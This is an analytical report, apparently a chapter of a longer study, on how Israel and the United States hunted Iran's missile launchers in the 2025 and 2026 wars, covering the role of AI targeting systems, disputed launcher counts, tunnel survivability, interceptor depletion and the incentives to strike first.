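The main evidence for AI's role comes from one unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose targets. According to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), which drew on AP's reporting, he said AI helped staff sift quickly through large amounts of data in an effort that began in October 2024. His job was to draw up a list of Iranian generals, with details of where they worked and how they spent their free time. AP interviewed ten current and former officials and could not verify everything they said.

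His account covers the selection of people and places as targets before the war, but not the search for mobile launchers, and no account of the war credits AI with finding one. Operators may have used image recognition on drone video, as several armed forces do, but no official has described this publicly. The target list took about eight months to compile, and in that time a larger staff could probably have done much of the work without AI, though less thoroughly.

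AI might still have weakened Iran's retaliation indirectly. The officer worked on the list of generals, and killing generals helped delay Iran's first salvo. But another security official told AP that the Mossad had relied on spies as well as AI to identify members of the Guards, so it is impossible to say how much AI contributed even there.

Israel's other advantages were older and better documented. The Mossad and the military had worked on the operation together for at least three years, and Israeli pilots had secretly flown over Iran since 2016 to learn the routes. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* reports that Israel had trained against the S-300 since 2007. A former Mossad official said most of the information for the opening attack came from hacking and intercepted signals, the kind of material AI is useful for sorting. RUSI's *Operation Rising Lion* (2025), written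 after three days of fighting, emphasised intelligence, surprise and missile defence.

Air superiority mattered most in Israel's hunt for Iran's missile launchers. Israel announced it on the fourth day, and by one Israeli navigator's account Iran never fired a surface-to-air missile. Israeli armed drones could then circle over the missile bases around the clock. A drone watching a tunnel entrance sees the launcher come out, so nobody has to search for it. Ruhe and Cicurel add that Israeli aircraft followed some launchers back to their storage sites. Faster software could have shortened the time to a strike, but without control of the air the drones would not have survived long enough to supply the images it needed.

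Comparison with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how much surprise helped Israel. Russia struck more than 75 per cent of Ukraine's air-defence sites in the first few days, but after American warnings Ukraine had moved most of its mobile systems hours earlier and saved about 90 per cent of them. Russia also took a day to update its target lists and seems to have assumed that every strike had worked. Iran had no comparable warning, and Israel tracked its targets up to the moment of attack. Iran's defences were also weaker than Ukraine's, so surprise does not account for the whole difference in results.

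### Counting launchers

The IDF's count of destroyed launchers rose through the war, and its statements did not always agree.

| When | Who | Launchers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | IDF | More than 120, a third of the force |
| 17 June | IDF | About half |
| 24 June | IDF | About 250, two-thirds of the force, with about 100 left |
| After the war | Israeli officials, in ProPublica | 80 per cent |
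| February 2026 | Ruhe and Cicurel | 293 hit and 92 blocked out of 480, with 95 left |

*Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* (Binnie 2025, Janes) notes that the IDF's spokesman spoke as if Israel had destroyed all 120 launchers in a single night, but an official said the next day that the total covered the whole campaign. The official's version is much more plausible, since Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* reports that about 50 aircraft took part that night and hit 20 missiles before Iran could launch them. The Jerusalem Post reported that even at the end of the campaign, some senior IDF sources said Iran had lost two-thirds of its launchers and others said about half.

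The later revision by Ruhe and Cicurel raises the number of launchers hit from 250 to 293 but lowers the share from 71 per cent to 61, because the original force was larger than Israel had said. If the new total is right, Israel had undercounted the force by 130 launchers, more than a quarter, despite having spies in the country and aircraft overhead. An attacker that does not know how many launchers its enemy owns cannot know how many survive. The revision also separates launchers that Israel hit from those trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances. Together they make up 80 per cent of the force, which may explain the figure the officials gave ProPublica. Trapped launchers were unusable for the rest of the war, but Iran could dig them out afterwards.

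Iran's rate of fire is a separate check on the claims. Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, counted about 200 missiles on the first night, 105 over the following night and day, 68 on 16 June and 37 on 17 June. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* puts the fall from 200 to 37 over the first five days at 82 per cent. The decline then became uneven, with 31 missiles on 18 June, 50 on 19 June and five on 21 June. Over the last week of the war, Iran averaged about 23 a day. Cicurel's total for the war is 574, slightly above the IDF's 550.

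Destroyed launchers can explain only part of the early fall in Iranian missile fire. If Iran began with 350 launchers, had lost half by 17 June, and had kept firing the rest at the first-night rate, it would have launched about 100 missiles that day instead of 37. Israeli strikes had also closed tunnels, cut communications and made crews reluctant to come out. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), they had pushed missile units from western to central Iran, so Iran had to rely on its longer-range missiles. Cicurel thinks Iran also chose to fire smaller waves, partly to expose fewer launchers at a time.

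A fall in launches does not prove that the launchers are gone, as the Scud hunt of 1991 showed. The evidence for 2025 is better, because satellite images show wrecked bases and blocked entrances, and the IDF published videos of individual strikes. But Binnie noticed that one of the videos showed the destruction of an old Scud launcher whose missiles could not reach Israel, possibly one that Iran had left in the open.

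### Why launchers were the bottleneck

By the IDF's figures, Iran began the war with 2,500 missiles and 350 launchers, or about seven missiles per launcher. Destroying a launcher could therefore prevent about seven launches, unless other launchers could fire those missiles, while destroying a missile prevented only one. By the end, Iran still had 1,000 to 1,500 missiles but only about 100 launchers, so it was running out of launchers sooner than missiles.

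The number of launchers also limits how many missiles can arrive together. A salvo overwhelms a defence when it contains more missiles than the crews can engage before reloading. With 350 launchers, Iran could have fired its planned 1,000 missiles in three rounds. With 100, it would have needed ten rounds, each small enough for the defences to handle, and the crews would have had time to reload after each one. Launching also reveals the launcher's position to enemy aircraft overhead, so the attacker loses more launchers with each round.

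Iran had designed its missile force to survive an attack, but not to fire quickly during one. It kept most of its missiles in tunnel complexes, which it called missile cities, too deep for Israel's bombs to reach. Crews stored missile bodies, warheads and liquid fuel separately and expected to assemble them underground, drive out to launch sites and fire. The plan depended on Iranian air defences protecting the tunnel exits. Instead, Israel collapsed tunnel entrances and hit launchers as they emerged. It later struck the engineering vehicles Iran sent to clear the rubble.

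### The Janes criticism

Binnie mainly criticised Israel for spreading its effort too widely in a campaign whose most urgent task was to stop missiles. The first wave did not hit every known missile base within range of Israel, and left intact a second base at Bidkaneh, south-west of Tehran, and one north of Shiraz. At the base near Kermanshah, bombs hit only some of the tunnel entrances, and at an angle, causing damage that Iran could clear. At the other Bidkaneh base, Israel hit the launcher sheds but seemingly not the tunnels. Meanwhile it bombed air bases at Tabriz and Hamadan, whose fighters mostly dated from before 1979, and two F-14s that may not have been able to fly.

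Israel had reasons for some of these choices. Its old tanker aircraft limited how much each fighter could carry, and eight small glide bombs could block several entrances, while one heavy bomb might destroy only one entrance. The Tabriz base reportedly held anti-aircraft missiles, and Parry and colleagues suggest that Israel struck it to leave the nearby missile bases undefended. Binnie accepts that attacking missile factories would slow Iran's rebuilding, though it could not affect the battle under way. Israel had gone to war partly to stop Iran from building a force of 8,000 missiles, so the factories were central to its aims.

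The criticism is stronger on timing. Iran fired about 200 missiles on the first night, more than a third of its total for the war. It could use any launcher that Israel had not struck on the morning of 13 June, whereas Israel could still have struck the factories a week later.

### How fast the interceptors went

Israel and the United States used interceptors much faster than they could replace them. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that American forces had fired more than 150 land-based THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-based SM-3s. Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* confirms at least 39 THAADs and 34 of Israel's Arrow-3s from video, which captured only part of the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calculates that the United States used about a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors it had bought since 2010, and planned to buy only 37 in the next budget year.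 It estimates the total cost of the defence at $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Israel has published no figures, but US officials said it was running low on interceptors by the end of the war.

American forces therefore fired about 0.4 interceptors for every Iranian missile, in addition to those Israel fired. If Iran had launched 2,000 missiles and the ratio had held, American forces would have needed about 840 interceptors, three-quarters of all the THAADs and SM-3s the United States had ever received. This is a rough calculation, since commanders ration interceptors as stocks fall, but it shows why Israel could not have relied on defence alone. Destroying a launcher that would have fired several more missiles saved several interceptors.

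The share of Iranian missiles that got past Israel's defences rose from 8 per cent to 16 per cent during the war, according to the Wall Street Journal. On 22 June Iran hit populated areas with 10 of the 27 missiles it fired, the highest proportion of any day. Cicurel attributes the rise to better missiles, cluster warheads and new firing patterns, while Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle suggests that Iran had also found places with few interceptors. An 82 per cent fall in launches therefore did not mean an equal fall in damage. The rise also gave Israel a reason to hit launchers early, because a state that expects to run short of interceptors gains more from doing so on the first day than on the tenth.

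### What each side learned about going first

Israel benefited from striking first. If Iran had fired the 1,000 missiles it planned to, and the same share had got through as in October 2024, about 225 would have landed in Israel. Over the whole war, about 50 or 60 did. This comparison overstates the benefit of striking first, because Israel let many of the October missiles land and Iran could not have launched 1,000 at once. But Israel's military chiefs had warned the public to expect heavier casualties than it was used to, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft. Planners in any country would see this outcome as evidence of a large first-strike advantage.

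Israel cannot count on all the same advantages again. CSIS warns that attacks from inside a country use up the networks that make them possible, and that these take time to rebuild. Iran is also unlikely to assume again that negotiations will protect it. Even with these advantages, the attack left Iran with about 95 working launchers. That was a success against a country whose missiles carried conventional warheads, but it would have been a catastrophe against a nuclear-armed state such as Pakistan.

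Iran's lesson was different, because it could not have disarmed Israel by firing first. In October 2024 it landed 32 missiles on one air base without damaging an aircraft, and in June 2025 it hit two others without interrupting operations. But firing first would have let Iran use more of its own missiles. It planned an opening salvo of 1,000 and managed 200, because Israel had already struck its launchers and sealed its tunnels. A government that has been through this needs less evidence of an imminent attack before it decides to fire.

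Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle predicted that Iran would respond by keeping launch units in the field in western Iran for long periods, so that some would survive a surprise attack and could fire at once. Before the war, Iran had placed missile canisters in firing positions in at least one location, but Israel destroyed them early. Doing this on a larger scale would require either good communications with scattered crews or prearranged orders to fire. The second option is cheaper and harder to stop. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle suggests that Iranian units probably already kept radio silence in the field and followed plans that were hours old, which might explain why Iran fired after the ceasefire began.

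Ruhe and Cicurel concluded in February 2026 that Iran's leaders had more reason than before to give up limited attacks announced in advance and to open with a large surprise attack. A more dangerous Iran would help to justify their recommendation that the United States and Israel concentrate on launchers. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about North Korea in a discussion of missile defence. North Korea also keeps missiles in mountain tunnels behind weak air defences, and the institute expects it to conclude that it must disperse them early in a crisis and fire first if war starts.

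Iran still had reasons to hold back. After American bombers struck its nuclear sites on 22 June, it fired only a small salvo at the US air base in Qatar, though it had more missiles left. An unprovoked attack on Israel would have risked bringing the United States in from the start. Iran could also protect its launchers by dispersing them early without firing, as Ukraine did with its air defences in 2022. But fuelling a liquid-fuelled missile takes time in the open. Israel might also mistake dispersal for preparation to fire, especially after June 2025, when each side had more reason to assume the worst.

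## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the 12-day war, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Danny Citrinowicz, who once led the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said the supposed aims were to topple the regime and dismantle its nuclear and missile programmes. By that description the war was preventive, like the one in 2025, because neither attacker acted out of fear that Iran was about to fire. Two of the world's best-equipped air forces, with AI built into their command systems, hunted Iran's launchers for more than five weeks, and at the end they could not agree on how many were left.

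### From February to December

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases around the Gulf, and within days it declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. About a fifth of the world's seaborne oil normally passes through the strait, and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. Heavy bombing continued until 8 April, when a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan took effect.

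The ceasefire was never secure. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. In June the United States bombed Iran again after President Trump complained of stalled negotiations, and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (WPLG, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states*, 2026). A week later Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed an agreement that lifted both blockades and allowed 60 days for talks. It took effect immediately, according to TheJournal.ie's *US-Iran deal to take ‘immediate effect’ after both sides sign agreement* (2026).

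The ceasefire lasted three weeks. Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait on 8 July, and three days later Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that Trump had declared the ceasefire over. By 17 July American forces had struck Iran six nights in a row and were boarding ships to enforce a renewed blockade, according to South China Morning Post's *US and Iran exchange blows in rekindled Middle East war* (2026).

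In early December the blockade was still in force. Iran was exporting almost no crude oil, and US officials put its losses at more than $33 billion, according to International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's top security council, insisted that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met Tehran's demands, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026). In practice, American warships escort merchant ships through the strait and have escorted more than 4,000 by the US count. Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026), an article in an unsigned newsletter, puts traffic in mid-November at about a third of its pre-war level.

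Trump says the war is effectively over, but both sides are preparing for more fighting. In November American strikes hit radars, missile launchers and mine-laying equipment on Qeshm Island in the strait, and Iran sent a drone against a radar in Bahrain, according to weekly reports by the Institute for the Study of War summarised in Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026). Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has told his commanders to expand their list of targets for retaliation. On 1 December an official of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that Iran would carry out a plan to break the blockade by military and other means, according to International Business Times' *Iran to Carry Out Plan to Break U.S. Blockade, Official Says* (2026).

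### Software and the pace of the strikes

The attackers hit about 2,000 targets in the first four days, or 500 a day. By the White House's count, American forces alone had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Many targets in these groups, such as headquarters and factories, do not move.

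American officials said they relied on Maven, a system that merges intelligence and proposes targets and weapons, to identify the most important targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it had replaced eight or nine separate systems, so an officer could find a target, choose a unit to strike it and start the attack from one screen. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets of one type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and other companies.

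Using damage reports to draw up the next target list is risky when the targets are launchers. If a report wrongly records a launcher as destroyed, the software will drop it from the list, and nobody will look for it again until it fires. Officials have praised Maven's speed but have not published how many launchers it found or how often its damage records were right.

Israel had prepared a bank of thousands of targets before the war. Once the fighting began, it used AI to plan and coordinate strikes from the General Staff down. A senior military official quoted in Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* said that some classified systems already contained AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks alongside human operators. The official said strikes on this scale would have been impossible even months earlier, but did not identify the systems or explain what the agents do.

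The Israeli air force uses a system called Tashan to identify launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire, so that it can locate and destroy them. This is stronger evidence that AI can help find launchers than the 2025 war provided, since no account of that war credited AI with finding one. But Tashan depends on a launch to find a launcher, as American pilots did in 1991.

Destroying launchers after their first shot is much more useful for limiting a long bombardment than for a disarming first strike. It prevents later shots, but a nuclear-armed state might need only one. Crews can also adapt. Sources told CNN that Iranian launchers were leaving immediately after firing, with some success.

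Israel also used AI for defence. A system called Rom combines sensors and radars to detect drones and warn troops, and the IDF credits recent upgrades with saving soldiers' lives in at least two incidents in Lebanon. Other software predicts where missiles will land. Software like this reduces the damage an enemy can do by attacking first, which weakens the case for a pre-emptive attack.

### The killing of Iran's leaders

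American and Israeli planners divided the targets, and Israel took on killing Iran's leaders. After about a month, by its own count, Israel had killed Khamenei and more than 250 other senior officials. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation that draws on unnamed Israeli security officials, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*.

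For much of the previous year, Israeli intelligence had watched the "Group of Five" (Khamenei and his closest advisers), which met almost every week. Officials had suggested killing its members before the June 2025 war but set the idea aside to concentrate on Iran's nuclear programme. The 2026 plan targeted them in the opening barrage. The group had arranged to meet on the evening of 28 February. When Israel learned that it would meet in the morning instead, the attackers rescheduled the start of the war to match. The barrage killed Khamenei, the minister of defence, the heads of the armed forces and the Revolutionary Guards, and at least a dozen others.

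Israel got much of the information by hacking street cameras, payment systems and security databases, some of which listed the places where leaders would go in an emergency. Iran had also made its own officials easier to watch by routing the country's internet traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut off its citizens. Anyone who got into those hubs could read messages to and from the leaders' guards and relatives. A classified AI platform searched all this material for clues to where leaders were and how they behaved. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who used to serve in Israeli military intelligence, said the data had always been available but "was previously impossible to process".

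Zimmt's explanation is plausible, since the volume of stolen data must have been enormous, but the officials did not say whether the platform, a hacked phone or a human spy revealed the change in the meeting time. The intelligence also had gaps. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where the clerics who choose the supreme leader were expected to gather, but they were meeting online. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

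The killings did not end the war. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence* cited unnamed former officials who said that strife within Iran's government had weakened the chain of command and left the country unable to launch very large salvos. But more militant subordinates often replaced the dead men, and Iran kept firing. A month into the war, Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable. This case gives little support to the idea that killing commanders will paralyse a missile force, at least where crews have orders or habits that let them carry on.

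The same strike provides evidence about the incentive to fire first. Negotiations had broken off, the United States had completed its largest build-up in the region for two decades, and Israel had killed many of Iran's commanders at the start of the previous war. Khamenei still met his advisers above ground in central Tehran. "Nobody can explain it," an Israeli official said. Iran also did not launch its missiles first, although Ruhe and Cicurel had written that same month that its leaders had more reason than before to open with a large surprise attack.

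Iran did not strike first in 2026, although it had strong reason to expect an attack and had lost launchers by waiting in 2025. Its restraint counts against the simple prediction that a state will strike first when it expects to lose weapons by waiting. Iran's leaders may have misread the danger, or they may have judged that firing first would guarantee an American assault that might not otherwise come. The second explanation would not apply to a crisis between two regional powers with no superpower involved.

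### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that investigators had concluded the United States was responsible. The investigation was still under way in May 2026, when Klare summarised what was known.

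The school had once been part of a military base. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. Klare writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list that had not received adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on human error.

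These statements are compatible. Software may have put the site on the list because the map marked it as military. In that case, the error began with the people who had failed to update the map, and a reviewer who checked the same map would have seen nothing wrong. The same mistake could have happened in a campaign planned entirely by hand. AI might even have prevented it, since a program that compared the map with recent satellite images might have detected the change of use.

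The greater concern is that the number of errors grows with the number of targets. If planners misidentified 1 per cent of the 13,000 American targets, they made about 130 errors, and at 0.1 per cent they made 13. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published the real ones, but no command can strike that many places without a few such mistakes. The Minab strike happened after the war had begun, so it is hard to say what it added to Iranian retaliation. In a limited operation such as India's strikes of 7 May 2025, one such mistake would probably have determined how the other side saw the whole attack.

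### The launcher count

The hunt for launchers seemed close to success in March. JINSA estimated on 5 March that Iran had lost three-quarters of its launchers, and expected the remaining 100 to fall to 70 within two days. On 9 March Trump said Iran had "nothing left in a military sense".

American intelligence agencies were more cautious, and their estimates of what Iran still had rose over the following two months. CNN published the first, which Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* compared with the Israeli military's own figure. The New Arab's *Battered not broken* reported another after the ceasefire. In early May the Washington Post reported on a CIA analysis for the White House, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*. The New York Times then described other classified assessments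 from the same month, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, made its own estimate in late May.

| When | Who | Estimate of Iran's launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | JINSA | 400 at the start, 75% lost, 100 left |
| March | Israel | 60 to 70% destroyed |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% left |
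| Early April | Israeli military | 20 to 25% usable |
| After the ceasefire | US officials | Up to 60% left |
| Early May | CIA | About 75% left |
| Early May | Other US agencies | About 70% left |
| Late May | FDD | About half lost |

The American and Israeli estimates of Iran's remaining launchers in early April differed mostly because the two countries counted losses differently. Many launchers were in tunnels whose entrances had collapsed under bombing. Israel counted these as lost because Iran could not use them, while the United States counted them as remaining because they had not been destroyed, so both estimates could be right. If Iran began with 400 launchers, 200 remained by the American estimate and 80 to 100 by the Israeli one, and the difference of 100 to 120 would be mostly launchers in blocked tunnels.

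Definitions do not explain the rise in the American figures from 50 to 75 per cent. The April figure already included buried launchers, so digging them out could not have raised it. Some launchers counted as destroyed must have survived, or Iran must have repaired or replaced them, or the agencies must have revised their estimate of the pre-war total. The Soufan Center (2026), a New York research group, noted in April that some of the supposed kills were probably decoys. Israel had also undercounted Iran's launchers before the 2025 war. The public evidence does not show how much each cause contributed, and the officials who leaked the assessments may have chosen figures that suited their side of an argument in Washington.

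American officials said in May that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its missiles. If it began with 2,500, as the Washington Post assumed, its stock had fallen by about 750. But according to a Bloomberg tally made during the bombing and reprinted by The Express Tribune, Iran had already fired at least 789 ballistic missiles. On those figures, either the bombing had destroyed very few missiles or Iran had replaced almost all of those it destroyed. One official told the Post that Iran had repaired damaged missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began.

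The percentage more likely refers to a larger stock. FDD points out that Israel tends to count only missiles that can reach it. JINSA thought Iran had about 2,000 of those and another 6,000 to 8,000 shorter-range missiles, which threaten the Gulf states and American bases. If 70 per cent of that total survived, Iran had lost between 2,400 and 3,000 missiles, of which it had fired perhaps a third. The Israeli air force estimated that on 5 April Iran had just over 1,000 missiles that could reach Israel, or 40 per cent of the 2,500 it started with. JINSA had expected Iran to have no more than 340 medium-range missiles left by 7 March.

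### Why the tunnels survived

Iran kept many of its launchers in bunkers and caves. One "missile city", outside Yazd in central Iran, runs more than 1,500 feet into a granite mountain. The attackers had few weapons that could reach that deep. The United States dropped some bunker-busting bombs, but planners held others back for a possible war with China or North Korea. They chose instead to seal many of the entrances and ventilation shafts, and officials said the results were mixed.

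Sealing a tunnel entrance stops launches only until the defender digs it out. Iranian crews reopened blocked sites with bulldozers and launched from them again. By early April the Americans and Israelis were bombing the bulldozers as well as the tunnel entrances. In early May, a month after the bombing stopped, American agencies judged about 90 per cent of Iran's underground missile sites to be "partially or fully operational". Iran could again use 30 of the 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

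The June 2025 war lasted only 12 days, so blocking a tunnel served Israel nearly as well as destroying it. The 2026 war lasted long enough for the difference to matter. To keep a tunnel shut, the attackers would have had to keep striking every entrance, and their munitions stocks were running down. By May, according to The New York Times, American forces had used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number they had left. They had also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten years' purchases at the usual rate, and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, about two years' production. In *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, Ben Ari (2026) still listed the drain on American stocks among the war's main costs.

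Iran's recovery continued through the summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*, citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes Ran Kochav, a former head of Israeli air defence, as saying the Iranians had "refilled their stockpiles". In November American officials estimated, with low confidence, that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. A Western official said Iran was making up to 50 a month, about half the pre-war rate.

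With its largest factories still out of action, Iran is building missiles from parts that it stockpiled before the war and others that it buys abroad through chains of front companies, according to *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). The stockpile will run out, so future production depends on those purchases. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) puts more weight on the obstacles, though the two papers partly answer different questions. The bombing probably did far more lasting damage to Iran's ability to build missiles than to the launchers and missiles it already had, because Iran could not move factories into mountains at short notice. On 10 November the Revolutionary Guards released film of what they said was a new missile city, although the site may be an old one.

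### What a wrong count does to a decision

The launcher figures show how a government could go wrong with the first-strike formula. Under that formula, a state should attack only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above L1/L2, where L1 is its expected loss from striking first and L2 is its expected loss from being struck. In the earlier example, the enemy has 100 launchers that each do one unit of damage, and the war itself adds another 50, so L2 is 150.

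On 5 March JINSA estimated that Iran had lost 75 per cent of its launchers. A leader who believed that a first strike would achieve this would expect to lose 50 + 25 = 75, and would strike if the chance of an enemy attack were above a threshold of 75/150, or 0.50. The American figures of early May imply that Iran had really lost about 30 per cent. A strike that achieved only this would lead to a loss of 50 + 70 = 120, and the threshold would be 0.80. If the leader put the chance of an enemy attack at 0.6, the expected loss from waiting would be 90. The leader would therefore strike, expecting to lose 75, but would actually lose 120.

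The threshold for buried launchers falls between these figures. Suppose a strike destroys 30 launchers and traps another 45, and the enemy digs out the trapped ones in time to do half the damage they otherwise would. The loss is 50 + 25 + 22.5 = 97.5, and the threshold is 0.65. The threshold is 0.50 if the war ends before the enemy clears the tunnels, and 0.80 if the enemy clears them at once. The value of a first strike therefore depends on how long the war lasts, which the attacker cannot know when deciding.

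The weaker state's side of the calculation is more reassuring. In the same example, it can destroy only ten of its opponent's launchers, so it expects to lose 140 if it fires first. If it believes the opponent can destroy 75 per cent of its force, its threshold for firing first is 140/225, or 0.62. If it believes the figure is 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 140/180, or 0.78. Iran knows better than its enemies what survived in its tunnels, which in principle should make it less anxious to fire early.

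The units of damage in this example are invented, and nobody started the 2026 war because of such a calculation. The estimates also describe the results of days or weeks of bombing, so an opening strike alone would have destroyed less. But the example shows how wrong real, well-informed estimates can be. The gap between 75 and 30 per cent is large enough to make a bad gamble look good, and it arose even though the attackers controlled the air, had spies on the ground and used the most advanced targeting software available.

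### Iran's fire and the Gulf states

Iran kept firing throughout the bombing. Bloomberg counted more than 2,400 Shahed one-way attack drones and 39 cruise missiles, as well as more ballistic missiles than Iran had launched in the whole 12-day war of 2025. In early April Iran was still firing 15 to 30 ballistic missiles and up to 100 drones at Israel every day. The missile rate was about the same as in the last week of the 2025 war, though this time the attackers had been bombing for five weeks.

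The White House pointed to a 90 per cent fall in missile and drone attacks. Losses explain some of that fall, but Iran was also choosing to fire less. The attackers had concentrated on the weapons that were easiest to count, and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought it quite possible that Iran was saving its launchers and relying more on drones. A Shahed needs no large launch vehicle, and American officials said that Iran could build such drones in small, easily hidden workshops.

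Many of Iran's targets were fixed. A Washington Post study of satellite and other images found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites in the region. International Business Times' *Iran Has Deliberately Struck Dozens Critical Infrastructure Sites Across The Gulf* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes damage to pipelines, power stations and a nuclear facility in seven Gulf countries. Drones also damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March. Rezaei has since named the American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf as targets if fighting resumes.

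Iran did not need advanced targeting to retaliate. It was hitting places that anyone can find on a map, as the attackers of Abqaiq did in 2019, while the United States and Israel were looking for lorries in the mountains. A state with a weak air force can therefore retaliate with cheap weapons even when its enemy has much better sensors. That ability ought to strengthen deterrence, but it did not prevent the war. Iran's neighbours also suffered the consequences of a decision taken in Washington and Jerusalem, because a government that hosts foreign bases or investments becomes a target whether or not it wants to fight.

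In the strait, Iran did as much with drones and mines as with ballistic missiles. "All it takes is one drone to hit a ship," Citrinowicz said, and no insurer will cover the tankers. Most of the anti-ship missiles along the coast had survived by early April because the attackers had not struck many of them. Destroying launchers aimed at Israel did little to reopen the strait, which became the main dispute of the war.

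### What it shows about regional powers acting alone

Regional powers cannot fight this kind of war alone. The United States fired more than 2,000 long-range cruise missiles at Iran, whereas India used about 50 long-range missiles in its largest strikes on Pakistan. American forces also supplied much of the intelligence and many of the interceptors, and carried out many of the strikes. Israel's jets could reach Tehran in two hours, but American ships and aircraft had moved to within minutes of the city before the war began.

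The war is most useful as an upper limit on how quickly conventional strikes can disarm a state. If the United States and Israel together could not destroy most of Iran's launchers in more than five weeks, a weaker state is very unlikely to disarm a comparable rival with conventional weapons in a few hours. The comparison is weaker for Pakistan, which is about half the size of Iran and has far fewer launchers to find, many of them within reach of Indian sensors near the border. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could also close tunnels much more thoroughly than conventional bombs did at Yazd.

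The 2026 counts also cast doubt on earlier ones. In 2025 Israel fought mostly alone and reported that it had put 80 per cent of Iran's launchers out of action, a better result than American agencies credited to Israel and the United States together in 2026. Israel did gain more from surprise in 2025, but its figure came from Israeli officials and a think tank close to them, and no American agency is known to have published a rival estimate. The 2026 dispute became public only because two intelligence services counted the same launchers by different rules and one of them leaked. A regional power acting alone would have only its own count, produced by people whose government had already decided to attack.

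American involvement affected both the decision to start the war and the fighting. It made the attack much stronger and may also have given Iran a reason not to fire first. India and Pakistan have no such partner when they strike each other. Israel could in principle attack Iran again without the United States, as it did at the start of the 12-day war, but Global Rift reports that the politician now forming Israel's next government opposes doing so.

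## How states responded: burial, dispersal, decoys and faster launch orders

Iran still had most of its launchers after five weeks of bombing in 2026, largely because it had put them under mountains and its crews could dig out the entrances. Other states that fear a first strike are also trying to protect their forces, and how this affects a crisis depends on what an opponent sees. Concrete shelters built in peacetime make a surprise attack less rewarding without threatening anyone. Moving launchers out of their garages during a crisis also makes them harder to hit, but the enemy may think they are about to fire. The cheapest measure is to authorize officers in advance to launch, which protects a state's ability to retaliate but weakens its control over when it does so.

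### Shelters and tunnels

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers with small drones that it had smuggled across Russia on lorries. The drones flew out of wooden cabins parked near the air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 had been hit, and about ten of those destroyed. Operators controlled the drones through mobile-phone networks, and the security service said that software took over on some drones when they lost the signal.

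The bombers stood in the open at bases that anyone could find in satellite pictures. Each drone carried a few kilograms of explosive, enough to set fire to a fuelled aircraft but far too little to break through a concrete roof. The raid therefore revived interest in aircraft shelters, which many air forces had stopped building after the Cold War. A shelter makes the strike itself harder, because the attacker needs a heavy, accurate missile instead of a cheap drone. It also hides whether an aircraft is inside. India fired roughly 50 long-range missiles in its largest strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. Against 50 fighters spread over 100 closed shelters, the same salvo would have destroyed about 25 fighters, even if every missile hit a shelter and broke through.

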